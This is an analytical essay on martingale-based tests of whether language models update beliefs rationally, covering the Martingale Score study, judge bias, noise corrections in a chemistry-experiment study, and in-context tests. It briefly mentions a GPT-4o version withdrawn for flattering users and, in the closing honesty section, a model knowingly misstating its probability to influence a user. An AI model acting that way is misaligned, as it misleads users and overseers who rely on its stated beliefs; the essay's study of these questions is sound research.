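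## Changes of mind during reasoning: the Martingale Score

Checking an update against Bayes' rule requires knowing how strong the evidence was. A weaker test, which doesn't require this, relies on the principle that a rational forecaster should not be able to predict which way it will change its mind. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to the written reasoning of six language models and found that their opinions tended to move further in the direction they already leaned, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. But models that start with cautious answers and then improve them would produce the same result.

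### Where the martingale property comes from

Write Y for the outcome, I₀ for the forecaster's information now and I₁ for its information later. An efficient forecaster's two probabilities are p₀ = E[Y | I₀] and p₁ = E[Y | I₁]. If the forecaster forgets nothing, I₁ contains everything in I₀. By the law of iterated expectations, averaging the better-informed expectation over everything the forecaster might learn gives back the less-informed one:

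E[p₁ | I₀] = E[ E[Y | I₁] | I₀ ] = E[Y | I₀] = p₀.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) illustrates it with two coin tosses. Someone estimating the chance of two heads starts at 25%. The first toss moves the estimate to 50% or 0% with equal probability, so its expected value after the toss is still 25%.

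The present probability is part of the present information, so it can't predict the update either. More generally, as Augenblick and Rabin point out, the average of f × (p₁ − p₀) is zero for any function f of past beliefs. Each choice of f gives a different test, and all of them can be run without knowing the outcome.

### How the score works

He and colleagues fit the line

update = a + M × prior belief + remainder,

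where the update is the later belief minus the prior one. The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1 and a is −0.05, a belief of 80% rises by 3 points on average, a belief of 20% falls by 3 points, and a belief of 50% stays put. This is entrenchment. A negative M means that strong opinions tend to weaken.

The slope M is hard to interpret without the intercept a. If M is 0.1 and a is zero, a belief of 80% rises by 8 points, but a belief of 20% also rises, by 2 points. The second belief has moved towards 50%, so the problem is mainly a general drift towards "yes". The published scores include only the slope. Augenblick and Rabin weight each update by 2p₀ − 1, which is positive above 50% and negative below it, so their test directly measures movement towards or away from 50%.

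### Forecasts, opinions and conference papers

Two of the six models came from DeepSeek (V3 and R1) and two from Meta (the Maverick and Scout versions of Llama 4). The others were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. All six are well behind today's best. They answered three kinds of question. The first were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. For the third, the model acted as a senior reviewer at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and used a paper's abstract and the arguments in its reviews to decide whether to accept it.

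The model reasoned step by step in one version, and two copies of it debated the question from opposite sides in the other. Each version had three prompt conditions: no special instruction, a "critical thinking" prompt instructing the model to consider that it might be wrong, and a "prior-conforming" prompt instructing it to "exclusively emphasize arguments in favor of your existing belief". The last prompt was meant to produce entrenchment.

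GPT-4o acted as a judge, reading the models' reasoning and assigning a probability before the first step and after each later one. The models did not state their own probabilities along the way.

### What the scores showed

The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 step-by-step settings, and 48 of these were statistically significant. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.103 for the Reddit opinions and 0.086 for paper decisions. The last figure ignores the signs of three negative slopes, and with the signs included the average is 0.057. Averaging the published slopes over the six models gives:

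| Step-by-step reasoning | No instruction | Critical thinking | Prior-conforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| Reddit opinions | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper decisions | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

These slopes are per step of reasoning. If the slope is 0.037 and a belief of 50% doesn't move, a belief of 80% rises by about 1 point in one step and reaches about 87% after six.

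The prompts worked as intended on forecasts, where the critical-thinking prompt lowered the average slope and the prior-conforming prompt doubled it. Elsewhere the critical-thinking prompt made almost no difference, and across all settings it lowered the average score only from 0.075 to 0.072. The three negative slopes all came from the prior-conforming prompt on paper decisions, where it should have produced the most entrenchment. Perhaps the models started from such extreme positions that they had little room to go further.

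Debate showed no clear pattern on forecasts. Twelve of the 18 slopes were negative, and none was significant. On paper decisions, all 18 slopes were positive, and their average of 0.14 was higher than the average for step-by-step reasoning. He et al. conclude from a regression on all the settings together that debate reduces entrenchment, but that doesn't hold for paper decisions.

DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained specifically to reason at length, had significantly lower scores than the rest. The team also tested the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 for flattering its users, and its slopes were close to those of the version that replaced it. This is not surprising, because the questions contained no user's opinion to flatter, but it means the score can miss flattery, a well-known way of failing to seek the truth.

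Settings with larger Martingale Scores also had worse Brier scores on forecasting questions. In step-by-step forecasting, the Brier score was slightly better than 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and worse than 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04. The association persisted when the team controlled for factors such as the model and the prompt. But they used the absolute value of the Martingale Score, which treats a slope of −0.04 as equal to one of +0.04. For debate on forecasts, where most slopes were negative and all could be due to chance, the absolute value does not measure entrenchment. Using the absolute value matters less for step-by-step forecasting, where all 18 slopes were positive. The team found no such association for paper decisions, and they attribute this to noise in which papers are accepted.

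### Whose expectation?

Under the martingale property, a Bayesian's expected update is zero when calculated with its own probabilities for what it will learn. A tester who averages updates over many questions uses the actual frequencies instead, which can differ from those probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and believes that a report it is about to read will be favourable 80% of the time if the event is going to happen and 20% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, it will move to 80% after a favourable report and 20% after an unfavourable one, and it expects each half the time. In fact, the source publishes favourable reports 80% of the time whether or not the event is going to happen. The forecaster's average belief after reading is therefore 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. A tester would find a predictable rise of 18 points even though the forecaster applied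 Bayes' rule correctly, because it was mistaken about the source.

He et al. describe the martingale property as the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, citing Molavi (2021), *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*. Molavi's main result, however, is that if there are finitely many possibilities and the forecaster initially gives each of them some chance, any pattern of later beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule, given suitable beliefs about the evidence. Average later beliefs have to equal the first belief only if the forecaster is right about how often each kind of evidence appears. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, therefore doubts that Bayesian updating can be tested in many environments. Augenblick and Rabin make the extra assumption explicit by supposing that the forecaster's first belief matches the objective probability.

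A failed martingale test is still informative, because efficiency requires more than following Bayes' rule. If the first and last beliefs were both efficient, the average update would be zero at every starting belief. A reliable nonzero slope therefore shows that at least one of them was inefficient, but not which one.

### A cautious start gives the same slope

Let p be the right probability given what a model knows. Suppose the model always starts by stating 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5), which is too close to 50%, and then states p after thinking. The update is 0.2(p − 0.5), and the first statement lies 0.8(p − 0.5) from 50%, so the slope is 0.2/0.8 = +0.25. This model would score as far more entrenched than the average in any of the study's three domains, even though thinking corrected its answer.

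A second model starts with the right probability and then talks itself into a more extreme one. The recorded beliefs can be identical.

| First belief | Last belief | Share that happen if the first answer was cautious | Share that happen if the model entrenched itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 66% | 70% | 70% | 66% |
| 34% | 30% | 30% | 34% |
| 18% | 10% | 10% | 18% |

The algebra shows what a tester would need to separate the two. The update is the difference between two forecast errors:

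last − first = (Y − first) − (Y − last).

Regressing each part on the first belief gives

M = (slope of the first error) − (slope of the last error).

The two slopes are 0.25 and zero for the cautious model, and zero and −0.25 for the entrenched model. Outcomes cancel out of the score, so it can be computed without them, but they are needed to estimate the two slopes separately. The outcomes of the forecasting questions are known, so the regression is possible there.

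Cautious first answers are plausible, since Bridgewater's system hedged even in its final forecasts and a model that has only begun to think has more reason to hedge. But some of the study's evidence counts against this explanation. Calibrated forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.25 or better, so where the score was worse than 0.25, the final beliefs were probably not the right probabilities, as they would be in the ideal version of the cautious model. The first beliefs may have been just as bad, though, in which case the reasoning did no harm.

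The small size of the effect also weakens the claim that entrenchment caused the poor accuracy. If first beliefs were calibrated and had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points around 50%, six steps with a slope of 0.04 would add only about 0.003 to the Brier score. Larger differences in Brier score between settings would need another cause.

He et al. also found that updates had a slight tendency to bring beliefs closer to the outcome. They measured closeness by the absolute distance between belief and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, moving from 70% to 80% reduces the expected distance from 0.42 to 0.38 but raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22. Both models in the table would pass this check, so the result doesn't favor the cautious one. Comparing the Brier scores of first and last beliefs would be fairer.

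Under the prior-conforming prompt, beliefs no longer moved closer to the outcome, and the slopes rose on forecasts. One-sided reasoning can therefore raise the score, but this doesn't show that a positive score under ordinary prompts comes from it.

Experiments give stronger grounds for suspecting entrenchment when the tester knows what the update should be. *DERELAB* (2026) tests how models update when new evidence introduces exceptions that overturn their earlier conclusions. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B, which is consistent with DeepSeek R1's low Martingale Scores.

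*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a different result for newer models. It compares the numerical estimates a model gives when a high number would be good by the model's own values with those it gives when a low number would be good. A second model extracted each estimate in order from the written reasoning. The bias grew from the first estimate to the last in every model, although in some the median gap between the two kinds of question stayed flat or shrank. A preference for good news should not affect an estimate at any stage, so starting cautiously would not justify the growth in bias.

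### The judge's beliefs

The probabilities measured in the study reflect the judge, GPT-4o, as much as the model being tested. GPT-4o was instructed to give its own probability after each step, "according to your assessment as an independent third-party observer". The first probability is therefore GPT-4o's opinion of the question before reading any reasoning, and the later ones show how far another model's arguments persuaded it.

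The judge also received all the steps at once, with an instruction to score each as if it had not read the later ones. If it did not fully manage this, the slope would be too high. An early score influenced by what comes later is too high exactly when the belief is about to rise. Suppose honest beliefs satisfy the martingale property, but the judge's first score already includes a share w of the coming update. With V₀ for the variance of honest first beliefs and V for that of the updates,

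M = w(1 − w)V / (V₀ + w²V).

If the standard deviations are 25 and 10 points and w is 0.3, a single update gives a slope of 0.033, close to the forecasting average of 0.037. Nobody has measured w, but a tester could remove the problem by showing the judge one step at a time.

To check the judge, the team compared GPT-4o's scores with those of three other models and two people. The correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.88, but they measure agreement on the level of belief, not on the updates. A judge can rank beliefs well even if it anticipates the conclusion. The two people did the same task as the models, but on only about 20 problems each.

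Random errors in the scores have the opposite effect, pushing the slope below zero. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for these errors and finds no entrenchment in its own experiments. The next section describes those experiments.

### Should thinking obey the rule at all?

In the derivation above, beliefs change because the forecaster receives new evidence, but a model reasoning step by step receives none. A perfect Bayesian would already have drawn every conclusion from what it knew, so reasoning would not change its beliefs.

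Real reasoners do change their minds by thinking, without new evidence, and the rule can be extended to them. Suppose someone gives each of many three-digit numbers a 30% chance of being prime, then checks each one for factors. Every probability moves to 0% or 100%, but if 30% of the numbers turn out to be prime, the updates average zero. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves a similar result, "No Expected Net Update", for an idealised reasoner that refines its probabilities for mathematical statements by thinking longer. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that such a reasoner does not expect its future beliefs to be wrong in any particular direction. The guarantee applies only in the long run, and to a procedure that no language model follows.

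The extended rule makes sense if the first belief is a considered guess at where further thinking will lead. The opening of a model's reasoning usually isn't such a guess. It may restate the question or mention a base rate, and the model hasn't been asked for a probability at that point. A writer who states a conclusion and then argues for it point by point will also seem more and more convinced to a reader, without having changed their opinion. Researchers could instead ask the model for a probability before and after it reasons, which would test two stated probabilities without needing a judge. They would still need outcomes to tell whether the first probability or the second was the poor one.

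Philosophers disagree about whether predictable changes of mind are irrational, even in people. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that people's political opinions often change in predictable ways, which violates the martingale property. But Dorst doubts that irrationality is the main cause of polarization, and concludes that theories of rational belief must account for such changes.

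### Testing a model on its own samples

The use of martingales to test language models began with a different design. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, asked whether models learn from examples in the prompt as a Bayesian statistician would. Suppose the prompt lists 50 flips of a biased coin, 35 of them heads. The model predicts the next flip, then adds a flip of its own by sampling from that prediction, then another, and so on. These invented flips contain no information about the coin. Averaged over many such continuations, the prediction for a later flip should therefore be the same as for the next one:

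P(flip n+1 is heads | first n flips) = P(flip n+k is heads | first n flips).

If the average drifts, the model's own output has changed its predictions. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination". In their example, a drug company has data on 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a model to fill in the other 50. The order of the patients is irrelevant, but a model that fails the test may give different predictions depending on which patient it fills in first.

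This design avoids having to choose whose expectation to use, because the model's own probabilities generate the data and so can't be wrong about how often each flip appears. The test also doesn't need a judge or assume that the first belief is accurate.

The tests used coin flips, numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and invented patient records in which a symptom made a disease more likely. The models ranged from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral to GPT-4. Given 50 observed coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Models failed more often when they generated 100 more. On the normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. Both models tested on patient records also failed.

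Long continuations are a severe test because small faults accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of erring at each flip will err at least once in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations, so the team relied mainly on short ones. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such failures refute the claim that models are exactly Bayesian, but argues that the useful question is how far their predictions depart from Bayesian ones in total.

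Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked small Llama and OLMo models to answer the same question up to 100 times in one reply, each time sampling from their own beliefs, and recorded the token probabilities of the options before each answer. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five answers from separate sessions into the prompt, as "seeds", removed much of the drift. Fine-tuning the models to make their early predictions match their later ones did too.

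The settled beliefs were not always better. The table gives the share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in each of three sets.

| | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

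Without seeds, the model drifted to a stable set of beliefs that was much less accurate than its immediate answer. The request may partly explain this, since writing a list of random letters in the right proportions is hard in itself. Less drift did not always mean better calibration. On CommonsenseQA, the five seeds reduced the drift but raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.13 to 0.20.

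Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but does not guarantee calibration. Training models on the Martingale Score, as He and colleagues suggest, would not guarantee calibration either, because a model could reach a perfect score of zero by never changing its probability judgments during reasoning.

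## Chemistry experiments and the effect of noisy measurements

A forecaster who learns something should, on average, become more certain. One whose probabilities keep swinging but who ends up no more certain than before has probably overreacted to weak evidence. Augenblick and Rabin turned this idea into a test that does not require knowing how strong the evidence was. A study of language models choosing chemistry experiments applied this test and the regression behind the Martingale Score, and both indicated overreaction. However, random errors in the recorded beliefs produce the same pattern, so the finding depends on how well the researchers corrected for those errors.

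### Movement and uncertainty

The movement of a belief is the sum of its squared changes. Its uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian with an accurate starting probability, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. For a single move from p₀ to p₁, the proof takes one line of algebra:

(p₁ − p₀)² − [p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁)] = (2p₀ − 1)(p₀ − p₁).

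The left side is the excess movement, meaning movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. The product on the right averages zero because the forecaster already knows p₀ and, by the martingale property, the expected value of p₁ is p₀. Excess movement also averages zero for every later move, and therefore for the sum of all moves. If the forecaster eventually learns the outcome, its total movement should average p₀(1 − p₀).

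Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, rises to 80%, falls to 60%, and then learns that the event happened.

| Move | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 80% to 60% | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| 60% to 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Total | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The two totals need to match only on average, so the excess of 0.04 is not evidence of a fault. In the earlier example of two coin tosses, someone starts by giving two heads a 25% chance. Their total movement is 5/16 if the first toss is heads and 1/16 if it is tails. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, although the movement on either path differs from it.

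A single path is evidence against Bayesian updating only if its movement is very large. Augenblick and Rabin show that a Bayesian who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07, which would take 13 swings between 30% and 70%. Low movement on a single path is never evidence, because a Bayesian's beliefs can also move very little. For example, if a politician will win unless they make a gaffe, their chance of winning rises slightly with each quiet day, and the squares of these small changes add up to almost nothing. Augenblick and Rabin therefore average over many paths, and recommend the test only for datasets with a total movement of at least 3.

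### What excess movement can and cannot show

Excess movement means that beliefs tend to drift back towards 50%. Two faults can cause this. Suppose a forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance receives news that is either favourable (four times as likely if the event is going to happen) or unfavourable (four times as likely if it is not). With this prior, the news is favourable 32% of the time.

| Forecaster | After favourable news | After unfavourable news | Average | Excess movement |
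|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 50% | 6% | 20% | 0 |
| Overweights the news (β = 2) | 80% | 2% | 27% | 0.040 |
| Underweights the prior (α = 0.5) | 67% | 11% | 29% | 0.053 |

The test can detect either fault but can't tell them apart.

The test can also detect a fault that calibration misses. A forecaster who remembers only the latest piece of evidence may be perfectly calibrated, yet their probabilities keep moving without the uncertainty shrinking. However, the test has no power for moves that start at exactly 50%, where 2p₀ − 1 is zero. Forecasters who never notice some of the evidence, or who start with a poor probability, can also pass. When simulated forecasters started at 60% instead of the correct 50%, the test rejected rationality in only 6% of samples of 100 paths, barely more than the 5% expected by chance.

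Human forecasters revise their probabilities too much by this standard. Augenblick and Rabin analysed about 593,000 forecasts of geopolitical events by 3,408 people and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People who revised too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half too.

### Models choosing experiments

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (September 2026), Akke, Yang and colleagues had five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) search for the best experiment in each of seven datasets. The datasets covered chemical reactions, proteins, peptides, solar-cell molecules and catalysts, and already contained the results of hundreds or thousands of experiments, so the team could look up the result of any experiment a model chose.

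In one task, the model chose from 1,728 possible combinations of base, ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst), solvent, temperature and concentration. It chose five combinations in each of ten rounds, and the prompt listed all the results so far. The first of three prompt versions gave the chemical names and properties. The second kept the properties but replaced most names with labels such as "ligand_1". The third replaced the chemistry with a choice among plants, vehicles and animals to maximise an unknown function.

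A judge model, GPT-5-mini, read 13,484 pieces of reasoning from six datasets. For each round and each component, such as the ligand, it estimated the probability that the tested model gave to each option being the best. The analysis excludes the catalyst dataset because beliefs about its mixtures were too hard to measure.

This design avoids two weaknesses of the Martingale Score study. Akke and colleagues told the judge to estimate the model's opinion rather than give its own. The judge also read each round separately, so the model's later conclusions couldn't influence its estimates.

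### Overreaction in every condition

After correction for noise, excess movement was positive and the slope of updates on prior beliefs was negative at every step with all three prompts. Akke and colleagues report similar overreaction for every model and dataset, and conclude that the models gave too much weight to new results.

Beliefs moved about three times as much on the first update as on later ones, which could be reasonable because the first results may be the most informative. But the models' beliefs also moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified. A few results from a large set of possible experiments are usually weak evidence, and the models may have overreacted to it, as Augenblick and colleagues found that people do. Or the models may have given too little weight to their earlier beliefs, which would also produce excess movement.

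The first update is hard to interpret when the prompt contains no chemistry. Before seeing any results, a model has no reason to prefer "Coupe" to "Pickup", so it should give every option the same probability. But it has to choose five combinations to test. If the judge treats these arbitrary choices as evidence of the model's beliefs, the recorded beliefs will start uneven and appear to collapse when results arrive. This problem can't explain the overreaction on later updates.

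Akke and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose. They added one to the number of times each option appeared in a batch and converted the counts into shares. With twelve ligands and five experiments, a ligand used in all five gets 6/17, or 35%, and an unused one gets 1/17, or 6%. These beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with the judge's and showed the same overreaction.

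The agreement is weaker support than it seems because the judge could often see the chosen experiments in the reasoning. However, in 35% of batches the model did not test an option the judge had given the highest probability, so the judge was not simply copying the choices. Choices are also an imperfect guide to opinion, since a chemist may test a ligand to learn about it while expecting another to be better.

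Models that overreact on average can still hold on to some prior opinions. In the reaction task above, the best ligand was the obscure CgMe-PPh, while the best-known strong ligand was X-Phos. With the chemical names in the prompt, GPT-5.4 chose X-Phos in 63% of its experiments and CgMe-PPh in 6%. Without the chemistry, it chose X-Phos in 12% and CgMe-PPh in 49%. In a fifth of its runs with the names, its reasoning never mentioned CgMe-PPh. Tests of belief movement can easily miss this kind of prejudice, because a model that never tries a ligand gets no results that would change its opinion of it.

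### How noise imitates overreaction

Noise biases these two tests towards finding overreaction, just as it biases the regression of errors on revisions. If a model's belief stays at 60% but the judge reads it as 65% in one round and 60% in the next, the recorded belief falls by five percentage points.

Write p₀ and p₁ for the true beliefs before and after an update, and e₀ and e₁ for the errors in recording them. The recorded prior belief is p₀ + e₀, and the recorded update is

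(p₁ − p₀) + e₁ − e₀.

The error e₀ raises the recorded prior and lowers the recorded update. If the errors are independent with variance σ², and V is the variance of the true prior beliefs, then the covariance between update and prior is −σ² for a rational agent. The variance of the recorded priors is V + σ², so the slope is

−σ² / (V + σ²).

If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and errors have a standard deviation of 5, the slope is −0.059. This is larger in magnitude than the average Martingale Score for step-by-step forecasts.

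Noise also adds 2σ² to the expected movement at each step, because each recorded change contains two independent errors. It does not affect the expected reduction in uncertainty, because errors lower the measured uncertainty by σ² both before and after the update. Errors of 5 percentage points add 0.005 per step, or 0.25 over 50 updates if they stay that large. This equals the total expected movement of a rational forecaster who starts at 50% and eventually learns the outcome.

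Augenblick and Rabin derived this second bias but considered it small in ordinary conditions. In one of their simulations, errors of up to about 10 points around a belief of 50% increased movement by only 8% relative to the reduction in uncertainty. That simulation had only 20 updates, and beliefs soon came close to 0% or 100%, where errors have to be small. They calculated that noise could explain the human forecasters' excess movement only if errors had a standard deviation of about 13 points at a belief of 50%, which they thought implausible.

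### Two corrections

To correct the slope, Akke and colleagues used the belief from one round earlier, p₋₁, as what statisticians call an instrument. Write b for a recorded belief. The corrected slope is

Cov(b₁ − b₀, b₋₁) / Cov(b₀, b₋₁).

The earlier belief is related to the prior belief, but its recording error does not appear in b₀ or b₁. If the errors are independent, they no longer affect either covariance. This correction can't be used for the first update because no belief comes before the prior.

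To correct the movement, the team estimated the noise from reversals. Two consecutive changes share the middle reading, whose error e₀ is added to the first change and subtracted from the second. A rational agent's true changes are uncorrelated, so the product of two consecutive recorded changes averages −σ². Multiplying that average by −2 gives 2σ², the amount to subtract from the movement. For readings of 60%, 65% and 60%, the product is 0.05 × (−0.05) = −0.0025, which gives a correction of 0.005.

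Akke and colleagues checked both methods on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly while searching for the best combination. They added about as much random error to its beliefs as they had estimated for the judge, and ran 300 simulated searches.

| Measure | Effect expected from noise | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of update on prior belief | −0.040 | −0.035 | +0.002 |
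| Excess movement per step | +0.025 | +0.024 | −0.001 |

Before correction, both tests would have wrongly found that the agent overreacted. After correction, neither result differed significantly from zero.

### Errors that carry over

The simulation used independent errors and shows that the corrections work in that case, but a judge's errors may be correlated. For instance, if a model keeps describing X-Phos as "proven", the judge may overestimate the model's confidence in that ligand for several rounds in a row.

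Suppose a fraction r of each error carries over to the next round and the rest is new. Errors then add −(1 − r)σ² to the covariance between update and prior. Using the earlier belief as the instrument still leaves −r(1 − r)σ² in the covariance. The corrected slope therefore keeps roughly a fraction r of the false overreaction, and the same calculation for movement gives the same fraction. If half of each error carries over, each correction removes only about half of the bias. Errors that never change cause no false overreaction, because they cancel out of every update.

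The correction for movement can also remove real overreaction. A model that reacts too strongly to one batch of results and reverses itself after the next produces the same pattern of opposite changes as noise. If this happened often, the models' true excess movement was larger than the corrected figure.

Neither correction can separate the judge's errors from random variation in the model's own opinions. This matters because the judge's errors don't harm the model's decisions, whereas random variation in the model's forecasts adds to its Brier score. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that large random changes in someone's genuine beliefs may be a fault that a test should detect rather than remove as noise. Having the judge read the same reasoning several times would measure its random errors directly, and sampling several answers from the model to the same prompt would measure the model's random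 variation.

The judge's numbers also may not always refer to the same event. The martingale property applies to beliefs about a fixed event, such as a ligand belonging to the best combination overall. The judge estimated which option the model considered the "strongest (best) choice", which in a given round could mean the best one to test next. The best option to test next may change for good reasons, even if the model's opinion of the overall best does not.

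The beliefs are marginal, meaning that each covers a single component, so they cannot represent an opinion such as "X-Phos works well, but only at 120 degrees". This loses information but does not necessarily bias the test, because a Bayesian's marginal beliefs also obey the martingale property. However, the judge may have had to reduce such conditional opinions to misleading single numbers.

Akke and colleagues report that the beliefs were badly calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.28 to 0.29, and interpret this as overconfidence by the model, the judge or both. Much of the error probably comes from their comparison. The judge's probabilities for one component sum to 100%, so the average probability per option is about 8% across the six datasets, but the team counted about a third of the options as "good". Even perfectly calibrated probabilities of being the single best option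 would be about 25 points too low by that standard, so the figures don't establish overconfidence. The beliefs did contain some information, since a good option received a higher probability than another option about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### What noise means for the Martingale Score

He and colleagues did not correct their scores for noise. Independent errors can't have created the positive slopes that the team interprets as entrenchment, because such errors would have lowered the scores and made the slopes look smaller than they were.

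If the true slope is M, the measured slope is

(M·V − σ²) / (V + σ²).

Suppose true beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. A measured slope of 0.037, the average for step-by-step forecasts, then corresponds to a true slope of about 0.079. Even modest noise could therefore have roughly halved the measured slope. It could also explain some of the study's negative slopes, such as the small ones in debates about forecasts.

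The agreement between judges doesn't determine how large this correction should be. If every disagreement were an independent error, a correlation of 0.78 would put σ² at about 28% of V and the true slope at about 0.33 per step. But a belief of 60% would then pass 100% within six steps, so much of the disagreement must persist between steps, perhaps because some judges are generally easier to convince than others. Persistent errors that are unrelated to the true beliefs also shrink a positive slope, because they increase the variance of the recorded priors without affecting the updates.

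This strengthens the evidence that the updates were predictable, but not the claim that reasoning made the answers worse. The positive slopes could still come from cautious first answers or from a judge that anticipated the later reasoning. The formula above does not cover the second case, because the judge's error would not be independent of the update.

The two studies also measured different things, since the models received new evidence between recorded beliefs only in the chemistry experiments. A model could easily become more confident in an opinion while thinking and then abandon it too quickly when data arrive.

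### Intending to explore

A good search has to balance testing variations on what already works against exploring options about which little is known. The models' reasoning referred to exploration in 92% of cases, and 94% of the exploratory ideas included at least one option that the model then tested. Yet the experiments the models chose were close to those they had already tried. Of the statistical search methods compared, only one stayed closer, and it works by changing a single component of the best result so far.

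Akke and colleagues had a judge rate how strongly each piece of reasoning expressed an intention to explore. For models without tools, this rating barely correlated with how much the chosen combinations differed from earlier ones. They conclude that the models meant to explore but lacked the ability to find informative experiments. As support, they report that instructing the models to consider the whole range of candidates did not significantly change how different or unusual the chosen experiments were, though they tried only one wording of this instruction.

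Noise could also explain part of the missing correlation, because random errors in the ratings would pull it towards zero. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with the number of exploratory ideas that the judge model listed in a separate analysis. But when the models could use a statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each untried combination, higher ratings of the same kind did go with more exploration, so the ratings contained some information about what the models would do.

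Removing the list of past results from the prompt, while keeping the tool, increased exploration further. Akke and colleagues infer that the list itself kept the models close to experiments they had already seen. The change had no consistent effect on performance, since a wide search works better on some datasets and small improvements on a good result work better on others.

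## What predictable errors can show about honesty

A forecaster is honest if it states the probability it believes, and accurate if its probabilities fit what happens. A forecaster that sincerely gives candidates a 90% chance is honest even if such candidates win only half the time. If it said 50% to please a cautious employer while still believing 90%, its forecast would be more accurate but dishonest.

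The forecast error combines these two things:

outcome − stated probability = (outcome − belief) + (belief − stated probability).

The first bracket is the error in the belief, and the second is zero for an honest forecaster. A tester observes only their total, so a predictable error shows that at least one bracket is predictable, but not which one. To separate them, the tester needs other evidence of what the model believes, such as its choices or its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a text).

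### Five sources of a predictable error

Suppose a model gives 30% to a group of events, and half of them happen.

| Source | What may have happened | Did the model state its belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The tester wrongly assumed that the model knew about an announcement | Yes |
| Poor use of information | The model read the announcement but gave it too little weight | Yes |
| Noise | Its answers vary at random, and the tester picked out those that came out low | Only on average |
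| Incentive | Its training penalised high forecasts more than low ones | No, though perhaps without any intent to mislead |
| Knowing misreport | It believed 50% and said 30% to influence the user | No |

All five sources can produce the same forecasts and outcomes, so a failed test doesn't show which one caused the failure. To find out, a tester has to vary one source at a time, for example by putting the announcement in the prompt, repeating the question, or changing what the model gains from its answer.

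### When a biased forecast is the best one to give

Economists encountered this problem when they tested human forecasters. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that the standard tests cannot distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one who has more to lose from errors in one direction. They studied 108 participants in an American survey who forecast the growth of national output in at least 20 quarters. Of these, 90 predicted too little growth on average.

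If errors in both directions are equally bad, tests reject rationality for close to 30% of the forecasters. When Elliott and colleagues allowed one direction to be worse than the other, the rejection rate fell to about 5%, which is what chance would produce. A modest difference was enough, and in most cases overprediction was the worse error.

This does not prove that the forecasters were rational. The second test uses the forecasts themselves to estimate the ratio of losses from overprediction and underprediction, which makes it easier to pass, and Elliott and colleagues warn that it probably has little power with so few forecasts per person. Wang and Lee (2014), in *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, applied the method to successive periods and found that the estimated asymmetry changed in both size and direction. Forecasters' real losses can change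 too, but a loss ratio that can reverse whenever the errors do is a weak explanation of those errors.

The same argument works for probabilities. Suppose squared errors cost a when the event happens and b when it does not. A forecaster who believes p and reports f expects a cost of

a · p(1 − f)² + b · (1 − p)f².

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives ap(1 − f) = b(1 − p)f, so the best report is

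f = ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

The odds of the report are therefore a/b times the odds of the belief. In log-odds,

log-odds of report = log-odds of belief + ln(a/b).

If a/b is 1/2, the forecaster halves the odds and reports a belief of 50% as 33%. This shifts all log-odds by the same amount, whereas hedging shrinks them towards zero.

| Belief | Report with a/b = 1/2 | Report if hedging halves the log-odds |
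|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 25% |
| 20% | 11% | 33% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
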